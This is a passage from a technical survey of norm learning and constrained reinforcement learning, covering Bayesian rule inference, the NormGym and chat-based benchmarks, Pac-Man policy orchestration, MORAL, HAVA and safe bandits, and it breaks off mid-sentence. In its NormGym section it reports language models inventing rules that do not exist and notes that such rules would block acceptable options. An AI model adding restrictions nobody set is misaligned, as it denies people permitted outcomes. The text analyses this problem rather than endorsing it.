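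An agent can learn norms from sanctions without representing them as explicit rules. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave simulated agents a classifier, trained on every sanction in the community, that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agents were also motivated to punish what the group punishes, and beneficial norms emerged. But such a classifier is no easier for a parent to read than a learned cost function.

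### False rules and lost obligations

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed their learner among three experienced agents that followed five of the 68 rules. A rule counted as accepted once its probability reached 95%, and after 300 steps the learner had accepted 83% of the five. Earlier methods, which learn habits from sanctions by trial and error, needed millions of steps. However, only 32% of the rules the learner accepted were in force. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so further observation added false rules faster than true ones.

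Some of the false rules the learner inferred described the environment rather than a norm. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became very dirty, and the learner concluded that moving around was forbidden when pollution exceeded 55%. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes testing such cases by removing people's means of rewarding and punishing each other and seeing whether the pattern disappears. A recommender can't run that experiment on a family, but it can check whether anyone ever had the opportunity to break the supposed rule.

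Other false rules overlapped with true ones. The 68 possible rules can be combined into about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to compare, so the learner updates each rule as if it were the only one. If an agent cleans the river at 45% pollution, the learner counts that as evidence both for a rule with a 40% threshold and for one with a 30% threshold, and may accept both. If it compared whole sets, one rule could explain the evidence and the other would remain in doubt.

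The learner also failed to infer a true rule because the rule was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the obligation and gave it a probability of only about 40%. A system learning from hospital records could make the same mistake if overworked staff often missed a check that everyone agrees they should make.

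Once it has these probabilities, the learner can obey every rule above a threshold, or it can draw a random set of rules according to their probabilities and obey that set for a while, as in Thompson sampling. Sampling makes obligations that take time harder to fulfill. If a rule has a probability of 90% and the agent draws a new set three times before it finishes the task, it completes the task only 73% of the time. In a test where experienced agents died and newcomers replaced them, the agents drew a new set every ten steps. The community kept its prohibitions even when agents lived only 50 steps, but it forgot its obligations even when they lived 600. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that sampling contributed to the loss of obligations.

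### When the true rule is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares only the rules on the list of candidates. Suppose the list has two rules that were equally plausible beforehand, and the observations have a probability of one in a million under the first and one in a billion under the second. The first rule then gets a probability of 99.9%. It would get the same probability even if a rule missing from the list made the observations a thousand times more probable. If the parent's real rule is "no horror unless an adult is watching too" but the list contains only rules about genre and time of day, a rule about bedtime may get a high probability.

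Language models can help extend the list. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), the learner keeps a small pool of rules written in English. After each observation, it reweights them, drops improbable ones and copies probable ones. A language model then rewrites only the rules that fit the data badly. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) pairs each English rule with a Python program so a computer can check the rule against every example. It also gives short rules a higher starting probability, which should discourage needless additions.

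*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a similar agent for a game in which players guess a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. The agent starts with five suggestions for each of seven kinds of feature, such as colour or stacking, and later keeps 25 rules at a time. It next tests the arrangement whose answer should change its probabilities the most. A wrong guess in this game harms nobody, but the most informative test of a social norm may be to do something that might be forbidden, so a recommender would have to ask the parent instead of showing the film.

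### NormGym: fifty norms that no model could know

A model that proposes rules may also be recalling conventions from its training data, which does not help with rules peculiar to one household. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn norms they could not already know. It uses 50 arbitrary norms written for simulated places such as a café or a library. Twelve restrict access, for example to one of three doors. Eleven govern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven allocate seats, doors or space, sometimes according to the colour of an agent's shirt.

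A newcomer controlled by the model spends 200 steps in a café with scripted agents that know the norm and at least one that doesn't. Agents can break the norm, but any that do get a red X visible to everyone. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and earns 10 for each of its two goals, so breaking the norm can't produce a net gain. At every step, the model chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm, with a confidence level.

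The researchers then fixed the last belief and tested the model in new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it had not seen. They arranged each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. These are the success rates in the café:

| | Access | Procedure | Queues | Allocation | All norms |
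|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm doubled its success rate, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The models applied what they had learned fairly well in unfamiliar places, where Opus 5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 40.7%. Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3% of café episodes.

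Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The human figure in the table counts only the best result for each norm. This shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but the average person may have done much worse.

Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement learner on each norm for a million steps. The better of two versions succeeded in 12.7% of episodes. Without penalties for violations and collisions, both versions completed nearly every task in the café. With the penalties, they reached few goals and waited on more than half of their steps because they had learned that waiting avoids penalties.

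### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other people's

The accuracy of the stronger models' beliefs rose quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations and sanctions continued. Accuracy improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

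In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without any sanction, but the model revised the rule only when one of its own moves drew a penalty. With the probabilities in the apple example, a learner 95% sure of a rule would drop to 50% after one contrary move and to 5% after two, even before counting the missing sanctions. People also seem to be less tolerant of exceptions than the model was. Penn Today's *The math of fitting in* describes research by the linguist Charles Yang and colleagues, who propose that people treat a pattern as a rule only when exceptions are very rare.

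The way NormGym presents information may exaggerate the asymmetry. The prompt stated in words when the model was sanctioned, while other agents' sanctions appeared only as marks in an image. The memory covered the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones with sanctions, and each record noted only whether the newcomer had been sanctioned. But forgetting can't explain the 173 moves, because they came at about three per step, so roughly thirty would have been in memory at any time.

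This matters for online systems because a model may have to violate a norm to learn it. A recommender with this weakness would have to show the child a forbidden film to learn that it is forbidden. A medical model with the same weakness would learn almost nothing from years of records in which doctors quietly complied.

Fine-tuning helped only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm, and a combination of the last two. The combination raised success from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes, and no other exercise raised it above 3.9%. Training on judging moves raised accuracy at that exercise from 53% to 80%, but the model barely revised its beliefs after watching others. A larger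 model might benefit more.

Models appear to learn better from others in tests based on group chats. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave models 38 invented conversations whose participants follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. The model sees examples of compliance, then writes the next message. Claude Fable 5 complied in 47.4% of conversations when simply asked to reply, and in 81.6% when told that there might be a local norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, but GPT-5.5's hardly changed. Gemini's gain may be inflated, because the researchers had discarded conversations in which a related Gemini model complied without examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers.

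A likely reason for the difference from NormGym is the content of the norms. A language model has seen many examples of answering bad news with a question and only has to recognise the style, but it has to work out from positions on a grid that a queue zigzags two cells to the left. A hint that a norm exists can't explain the difference, because NormGym also gave one by requiring models to state a belief about the norm at every step.

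*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) lets the chats continue, with simulated members who react to violations. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour after 84.3% of sanctions. Across all six models, direct criticism worked about 80% of the time and mocking imitation only 61%. For Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more examples of compliance before the first violation went with fewer violations after it. The correlations were modest (−0.33 and −0.24), and they don't prove that the examples taught the norm, because a model that already tends to comply with a norm will make its first mistake later and fewer mistakes afterwards.

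### When the sanction is silence

*Reading the Room* tests a form of disapproval that carries less information. A small language model, the newcomer, answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by reading those of two other models. The other models share their answers only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with an invented word. Otherwise they send "No response."

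A newcomer that could only look back at earlier exchanges largely failed to follow the norms. The researchers therefore passed its drafts to a second model, which edited them to fit the community. One version of this editor imitated other members' messages, while another wrote down a rule and then applied it. Imitation was the most reliable, with an average success rate of 61% in following norms. The rule-writing version reached 63% with the largest editing model but only 12% and 6% with two smaller ones, because a mistake in the stated rule affects every later edit.

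The researchers then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, like writing in lower case. Editors that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits. When the norm was to include one symbol, one learned rule also required a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Editors that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat less, but even among these editors, copying increased with the accuracy of their descriptions of the norm.

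Giving the habits a downside did not help. When messages were limited to 200 words and members opened with a sonnet or a long list, which left less room for anything else, the best editing model's success in following norms fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

Much stronger models in NormGym also added rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% repeated the task instructions. In one case it described the queue correctly, then added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. Such errors barely lower the success rate, since a newcomer can usually walk around an imaginary forbidden area and still reach its goal. In a recommender, however, each invented rule would remove acceptable films.

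### What the parent gains by reading the rule

Extra rules do less harm when someone can delete them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner ended up with about thirteen rules, four of them correct. A parent could review thirteen sentences in a few minutes, and people who can't state their own rule may still recognise it, or see at once that a proposed one is absurd. This takes far less of their time than providing the 5,000 labels in the film experiment. It won't work for norms that can't be put into a sentence, and a parent reading a list may not notice what is missing from it.

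The parent's corrections also have to affect what the system does. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9.3% of NormGym's café episodes even with the exact norm in its prompt. It almost always reached its goals in those episodes, so nearly all of the failures were violations of that norm. If a language model chooses the films, a correct rule in its notes is therefore only weak evidence that it will follow the rule, and designers have to check whether it does.

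It is safer to turn the approved sentence into a program, as the Zendo agent does to test its guesses, and have the program remove forbidden films before the rest of the system chooses among those left. The translation can still go wrong, and the program needs accurate labels for what each film contains. But the rule the parent approved is then much closer to the one that determines what the child can see.

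## Combining a norm-following policy with a reward-seeking one

A program can remove forbidden films only if someone has stated the rule. When designers have only demonstrations of the norm, they need another way to account for both the norm and the reward in each decision. They can combine the two in the training data, in the reward function, or in the choice between two finished policies. Where they combine them affects how well the system performs and what an overseer can check afterwards.

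### Three places to combine them

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) describe all three options and test the last in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Three of these researchers had also worked on Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling.

To combine norm and reward in the data, designers first train a policy on reward alone and record what it does. They add these recordings to the demonstrations of the norm, use IRL to find one reward function for the whole collection, and train a policy on it. An overseer can check how many examples of each kind went in, but cannot trace a later decision back to either kind. The two kinds of examples also contradict each other. If half of the examples choose a forbidden film and half avoid it, IRL may produce a reward function that gives almost the same reward for either choice.

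Designers can combine the two in the reward by learning a bonus or penalty from the demonstrations, adding it to the task reward, and training one policy on the sum. An overseer can then see how norms are weighed against the task, for example that one violation cancels out five units of task reward, but can't see when the policy is making that trade. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, which penalises the agent for favouring actions that people almost never take and rewards it for actions that people strongly prefer. In one simulated task, a robot fetched milk across a room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward covered only fetching the milk, but the robot learned from synthetic human data to comfort the crying babies and walk around the others.

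The third option keeps two complete policies, one trained to follow the norm and the other to maximise reward. Another learner, the orchestrator, decides at each step which of them acts. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this option because an overseer can always see which policy is in control.

### Policy orchestration in Pac-Man

Their test used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 for colliding with a ghost and 1 for every step. Capsules make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The researchers constructed a norm against eating ghosts, even though eating them raises the score. They then built the system in four steps.

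1. They trained a policy with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, replaced 3% of its actions with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. No people took part.
2. They ran IRL on the demonstrations. It described each step by four features: dots eaten, a win, ghosts eaten and a loss. The learned weights were 0.003, 0.055, −0.971 and −0.234. Reinforcement learning on this learned reward produced the norm policy.
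3. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own score produced the reward policy.
4. They trained a contextual bandit with the two policies as its arms, using Thompson sampling. Its context was a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost.

After each step, the orchestrator receives

w [r_norm + γV_norm(s′)] + (1 − w) [r_game + γV_game(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and w is the norm weight, which the paper calls λ. The terms r_norm and r_game are the learned reward and the game score for that step. V_norm(s′) is the total learned reward to expect if the norm policy plays on from s′, and V_game(s′) is the total score to expect if the reward policy does. These values account for the later consequences of a move.

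The formula has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Each value is calculated as if its own policy will stay in control from then on. When Pac-Man is next to a scared ghost, V_game includes the 200 points for eating it, while V_norm includes almost no penalty because the norm policy would turn away. The sum therefore includes the points with almost no penalty, although no single way of playing could earn those points and avoid the violation.

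On its own, the norm policy ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points. The reward policy scored 1,676. Behaviour changed abruptly as w increased. The agent ate many ghosts up to w = 0.215 and almost none from 0.22.

The threshold formula for the weighted bandit score explains most of this. The researchers had rescaled the learned weights to about the same total size as the game's, so eating a ghost loses about 930 points on the learned scale. If we count only the step on which Pac-Man eats the ghost, the violation stops raising the combined score at w = 200/(200 + 930), or about 0.18. The effect on later states may account for the remaining difference. The change is abrupt because the trade-off is the same for every scared ghost, so the decisions all switch at about the same weight. In a film recommender, each film would have its own threshold, and violations would increase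 more gradually as w fell.

The value 0.22 is meaningful only in this set-up, because IRL determines the learned weights only up to scale. Doubling them would lower the one-step threshold from 0.18 to 0.10, even with the same demonstrations. The ratios between the weights are also unreliable. As a check, the researchers ran IRL on games played by the reward policy, and the learned weights made a ghost worth twice as much as a win, although a win is actually worth two and a half ghosts. Both sets of weights led to much the same play, so the demonstrations were not enough to tell them apart.

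This early experiment also made the norm easy to learn. "Ghosts eaten" was already one of the four features, so IRL only had to find that its weight was strongly negative. If no feature had captured the norm, as in the earlier example of two drugs prescribed together, no set of weights could have expressed it.

The experiment also left the orchestrator little room to improve on the norm policy. Noothigattu and colleagues calculate that a player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370 points, about 100 more than the norm policy's average. The results show that the orchestrator can switch sensibly between policies, but not that switching is much better than using the norm policy throughout.

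### What a log of policy switches reveals

At moderate values of w, the orchestrator used the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, used the norm policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. An overseer can see the pattern in a log of the switches and check it against the orchestrator's coefficients, since each policy has only two.

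The log does not show why the policy in control chose its move. The reward policy learned in a game where ghosts are worth 200 points, so it may head for a capsule to hunt them. The log would show only that the reward policy was in control when no violation was possible.

The log also doesn't record whether the system complied with the norm. When the norm policy eats a ghost, as it did about three times in 100 games, the entry looks like any other entry for that policy. When both policies would have made the same move, switching between them doesn't change what the system does. Designers could make the log more useful by recording the action each policy proposed and the norm penalty the system predicted for it. The log would still miss any violation that the learned norm doesn't cover.

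Keeping the policies separate also limits the system to the actions they propose. Suppose the reward policy proposes a horror film that would earn a reward of 0.9, and the norm policy proposes a documentary that would earn 0.3. A permitted comedy would earn 0.8, but the orchestrator can't recommend it because neither policy proposed it. A single policy trained on the combined reward could find the comedy.

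### MORAL: asking people for the weight

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) combine rewards for this reason in *MORAL* and accept that the result is harder to interpret. Their method also means the designer does not have to choose w. It first uses IRL to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then trains a policy on a weighted sum of these functions and the task reward. From time to time, an expert sees two examples of the policy's behaviour and chooses the better one. Each choice changes the probabilities of the possible weights.

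The update assumes that people usually prefer the behaviour with the higher weighted total, U:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))).

In an invented example, behaviour A earns 3 units of task reward and 1 of norm reward, and behaviour B earns 1 and 2. The expert should prefer B with a probability of 60% if the norm weight is 0.8, but only 20% if it is 0.2. Choosing B therefore triples the odds that the weight is 0.8 rather than 0.2. MORAL searches for the pair of behaviours whose comparison should rule out the most weights.

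In one simulated test, an agent could rescue six people or operate a fire extinguisher, and the task reward covered only the extinguisher. MORAL learned about rescuing from 50 synthetic demonstrations. It also used comparisons from a simulated expert, which always preferred the behaviour that saved more people and considered the extinguisher only when the numbers were equal. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned its entire reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The gap is partly due to MORAL having the task reward and the demonstrations, which the other method lacked.

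A parent could realistically answer twenty-five comparisons, but here a program answered them all, and its answers were consistent. In a second task, the policies matched the requested priorities much less closely when 10% of the answers were random.

MORAL also limits how far bad answers can change the norm. In that second task, one demonstrator helped people and another cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. The weights can't be negative, so combining two rewards that both discourage breaking vases can't encourage it. This protection requires every reward in the mixture to discourage the behaviour. When the mixture included a task reward for deliveries, which ignored vases, the agent broke more of them as that reward gained weight.

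### HAVA: strict rules and a reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) treats written and unwritten norms differently. Legal and safety rules are strict, so if the agent chooses an action they forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The agent may violate norms learned from data, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number ρ between 0 and 1 that scales its later rewards. A positive reward r becomes ρr and a negative one becomes (2 − ρ)r, so when ρ is 0, the agent gets no positive rewards and its negative rewards double.

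After each action, the reputation becomes the smaller of

ρ + α(exp(ρ) − 1) + 0.001 and δ.

The number δ is 1 if the action complied with both kinds of norm. It falls towards 0 as the action departs from them, and reaches 0 at a distance the designer sets. One serious violation can therefore destroy the agent's reputation at once, while recovery takes several compliant actions. The designer controls the speed of recovery through α.

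A small grid world illustrates the effect of α. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal, and the learned norm is to keep off the lawn. The table lists the discounted return of three routes.

| α | Compliant steps to full recovery | Worst violation | Lesser violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
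| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The agent gains by crossing the lawn if its reputation recovers before it reaches the goal. It therefore still trades the learned norm off against reward, and how much it loses by a violation depends on how soon afterwards a large reward arrives. At α = 10, a recommender could show a forbidden film and receive its full reward again after showing four acceptable ones.

Varys and colleagues also tested HAVA on a simulated car that had to cross a junction quickly. The strict rules covered collisions, priority and the speed limit, and the system learned normal acceleration from simulated drivers, who took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With only the strict rules, the car crossed legally in about 150 steps but accelerated aggressively. With only the learned norms, and the simulator's safety rules switched off, it drove through without stopping in about 160 steps. With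 both, it took about 225 steps, close to the simulated drivers' times.

This result appeared only at the lowest of the three values of α tested. At the other two, the car crossed in about 200 steps. The paper describes the final policy as statistically indistinguishable from human driving, but the drivers were simulated, and a test that finds no difference doesn't prove there is none. HAVA also accepts any legal behaviour that appears in its data, even if most people would consider it antisocial.

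### Whether the learned reward represents a norm

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic objection to policy orchestration in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other standards have in common. They argue that an action can be morally right or wrong only by a moral standard distinct from the agent's own goals. For a reinforcement learner, this standard would be a separate moral reward function. The reward behind the norm policy in Pac-Man instead mixes the game score with a penalty for eating ghosts, so they conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral or immoral.

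The learned weights support the objection. After rescaling, the supposed norm reward gives about 3 points for eating a dot and 53 for a win, and subtracts 225 for a loss and 930 for eating a ghost. If Pac-Man dies without eating a ghost, it loses 225 points even though it has broken no norm. An overseer who sees a low norm score therefore can't tell whether Pac-Man broke a norm or just played badly.

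The mixture arises because the demonstrator was trying both to win and to avoid ghosts, and IRL infers a reward that reflects both goals. When designers know the task reward, they can hold it fixed and learn only the rest of the demonstrator's reward, as Hugessen and colleagues do in the version of IRL described earlier. In Pac-Man, the only thing left to learn is a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost.

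### Weighted trade-offs and strict priority

Another approach is to rank the norm strictly above the reward, so that the system compares rewards only between options that are equally good by the norm. This doesn't help unless designers first separate the norm from the task. If the norm score still mixes the two, even one extra dot changes it, so two options will rarely tie and the game's own score will hardly ever affect the choice.

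Giving a norm strict priority over reward is different from giving it a weight in the reward. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider a person for whom any chance of a particular outcome is worse than every safe alternative. They prove that no single reward can represent such preferences in general. With a single reward, a small enough risk barely changes the expected total, so a better safe outcome can always compensate for it. The person instead needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and compares expected rewards only when the probabilities are equal.

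In a fixed, finite problem, however, a large enough weight produces the same behaviour as strict priority. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any number of ranked objectives. It holds because a finite problem has a smallest nonzero difference in norm cost, and the weight only has to make that difference outweigh the largest possible gain in reward. If breaking the norm always adds at least 0.1 to the cost and never gains more than 5 units of reward, any penalty above 50 per unit of cost prevents it. A penalty of 50 corresponds to a norm weight w of about 0.98.

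Like the fixed penalties described earlier, this weight can become too small when the problem changes. If a new film adds only 0.01 to the cost and still gains 5 units of reward, the weight has to rise above 500.

The weight needed can differ even between versions of the same game. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, simulated five agents that gather apples to survive and can donate their surplus to others. The researchers trained a reference policy that put the ethical reward strictly first, then searched for the smallest weight on that reward that produced equally ethical behaviour. This weight was 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient gatherers and 1.72 when four were. With these weights, the whole group survived in 100% and 98% of runs respectively, compared with 10% and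 66% without the ethical reward. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and made them only marginally more ethical.

Strict priority avoids this search, but it is sensitive to estimation error when the norm is learned. If the system estimates the permissibility of two films at 0.93 and 0.92, it must choose the first, even if the difference is noise and the child would much prefer the second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes the priority by keeping every policy within a set tolerance of the best on the first objective, then choosing among them by the next. With a tolerance of 0.05, the system would choose the film the child prefers. But it could also give up that much compliance for any gain in reward, however small.

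A strict ranking can also misrepresent the norm itself. A medical system that gave strict priority to avoiding a side effect would withhold an effective drug to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of that side effect. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that people would never trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

Knoks and Slavkovik have a related reservation about systems with several separate, ranked rewards, such as the one in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026). They prefer such systems because these at least contain distinct moral standards, but the ranking is fixed, whereas the importance of a moral consideration usually depends on the circumstances. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet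 a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' system counts the agent's own task as a moral value, "achievement", which may rank above other moral values, though never first.

Designers can use both approaches by giving strict priority only to rules that someone has read and approved, and treating inferred norms as penalties that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If a wrongly inferred norm had strict priority, the system would have to follow it no matter how much reward was lost. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes a similar but untested design. A filter first removes actions that break non-negotiable rules, and an orchestrator then chooses between policies according to the context. The orchestrator would still need a reward to learn when to switch,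 and the paper leaves open whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number.

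## Limiting exploration when the constraint is uncertain

A system that is still learning about rewards has to try options it knows little about, and some of them may break the norm. In the earlier example, Thompson sampling picked a barely tested option in almost one in five rounds. Safe bandits restrict such trials by starting from an option that designers know to be acceptable and adding another only when the evidence shows that it very probably satisfies the constraint.

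### Adding options as the margin shrinks

Suppose each option has a vector of features x, and its expected cost is the dot product φ·x, where φ is an unknown vector of weights. The system estimates φ from the costs it has observed, and plays an option only if

φ̂·x + β √(xᵀA⁻¹x) ≤ τ,

where φ̂ is the estimate and τ is the limit. The second term on the left is the margin for uncertainty. The matrix A works like Bₖ in Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, except that all the options share it, so the margin shrinks for options that resemble those already tried. The theory gives a value of β that makes all the upper bounds hold in every round with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

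If an option has an estimated cost of 0.30 and the limit is 0.50, a margin of 0.25 means its cost could be as high as 0.55, so the system excludes it. With a margin of 0.15, the upper bound is 0.45 and the system may choose it. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of relevant observations, so reducing it from 0.25 to 0.15 takes about 2.8 times as many observations.

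The system can't try an option until it has evidence that the option is safe, so that evidence has to come from other options. This works well for drug doses. Suppose a dose x between 0 and 1 causes harm φx, which must not exceed 0.5, and doctors know that φ is at most 2. Any dose up to 0.25 is then safe. If trials at low doses show that φ is at most 0.8, doses up to 0.625 are also safe.

A system can't test an uncertain film gradually, as it could test a drug by raising the dose in small steps. If a horror film has features that no permitted film shares, its margin stays wide however many comedies the system shows. Lindner and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of interactive constraint learning. A method that tried only options it was sure were permitted got stuck in every test environment except one, which they had built so that the permitted options lay next to each other.

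In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) proved regret bounds for an algorithm of this kind. It first plays random options from a small set known to be safe. It then picks the option with the highest plausible reward among those that pass the test. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every round.

Regret over T rounds grows like √T, as it would without a constraint, if the best permitted option lies a known distance below the limit. Otherwise the proven bound grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In this linear setting, the T^(2/3) bound applies whenever the norm rules out the most rewarding option, because the best permitted option then lies exactly on the limit. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling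 with Side Information*, restored √T growth with a version of Thompson sampling. Its random draws also enlarged the set of safe options faster.

### Limits on averages, outcomes and reward

A limit on expected cost can still allow individual decisions that exceed it. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, apply the limit in every context, but to a randomised decision. If the limit is 0.1, a recommender may show a film with a cost of 1 with 10% probability on any evening, as long as the alternative has zero cost. The system can therefore explore an uncertain film by showing it rarely, even though it can't scale down a single showing. If the norm is strict, however, each showing of a film that breaks it is still a violation.

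A budget is looser because it limits only an average over many rounds or contexts, like the soft constraints described earlier. Many budget methods add up the differences between cost and budget, so a cautious round cancels out a bad one.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, count only cost above the budget. Like Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, their algorithm combines reward and cost in a weighted score, but in every round it resets the weight to the smallest value that brings the estimated cost down to the budget. In simulations of a quadrotor and a building's control system, the total excess was six to nine times lower than with earlier methods. Their bound on the total excess grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round falls towards zero, but the total may keep rising.

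Even an option with an acceptable expected cost can turn out badly on a particular occasion. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) therefore limit the realised cost (the cost that actually occurs). They consider doses whose benefit, cost and unpredictability all increase with size. To allow for random variation, the system adds a margin of κ√(2 log(1/δ)), where κ measures the size of the variation and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding the limit.

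With κ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this margin is about 0.245. A full dose with an expected cost of 0.30 then has an upper bound of 0.545, so the system has to reduce the dose by about 8% even if it knows the expected cost exactly. If uncertainty in the estimate adds another 0.15 to the margin, the reduction is about 28%.

In the synthetic tests, this method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the expected cost. The regret bound does not count the reward lost to the extra caution, because the benchmark policy is subject to the same limit on realised cost. The probability δ applies to each round separately, so even a δ of 0.1% allows about ten violations in 10,000 rounds.

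Conservative bandits keep the learner's total reward above a fraction 1 − α of what an existing policy, the baseline, would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced the idea for companies that want to experiment without losing much revenue. The learner takes the promising action if the reward condition allows it and otherwise follows the baseline, as *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) explains.

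Each round in which the learner follows the baseline allows it to experiment more later. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. After 20 rounds, the learner has earned 10 and needed only 9, so it can go two rounds with no reward and still meet the condition. The calculation doesn't include norms, so a horror film with a high rating from the child satisfies the condition better than a dull film that the parent approves of. Later versions, such as *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), apply the condition in every round, but the condition is still a minimum for reward.

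The table compares what these methods assume and how their regret grows, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features.

| What the method limits | Main assumptions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, every round (Amani and colleagues) | A small safe set to start from; losses that reveal the cost | √T or T^(2/3) |
| Expected cost of a randomised decision, every context (Hu and colleagues) | A safe action with a known cost; observed costs | √T |
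| Average cost (Pandit and colleagues) | Some policy that stays a distance m below the budget; observed costs | √T / m |
| Realised cost, with a set probability (Dragazis and Pacchiano) | A zero dose is safe; a known dose-response curve; a bound on random variation; observed costs | d√T |
| Shortfall in reward against a baseline | A baseline policy with known or estimated rewards | √T for one recent method |

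The algorithm in the last row does better than the guarantee requires. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that the guarantee alone allows regret of order αT relative to the best policy, because a learner can satisfy it without ever improving on the baseline.

### The price of never exceeding the limit

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) show in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* how much the safe starting option matters. Their strict method draws random plausible values for the reward and the constraint, then finds the best option under those values. That option may not be safe, so the method moves it back towards the known safe one until the upper bound on its constraint value meets the limit.

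The regret grows like √(d³T), multiplied by

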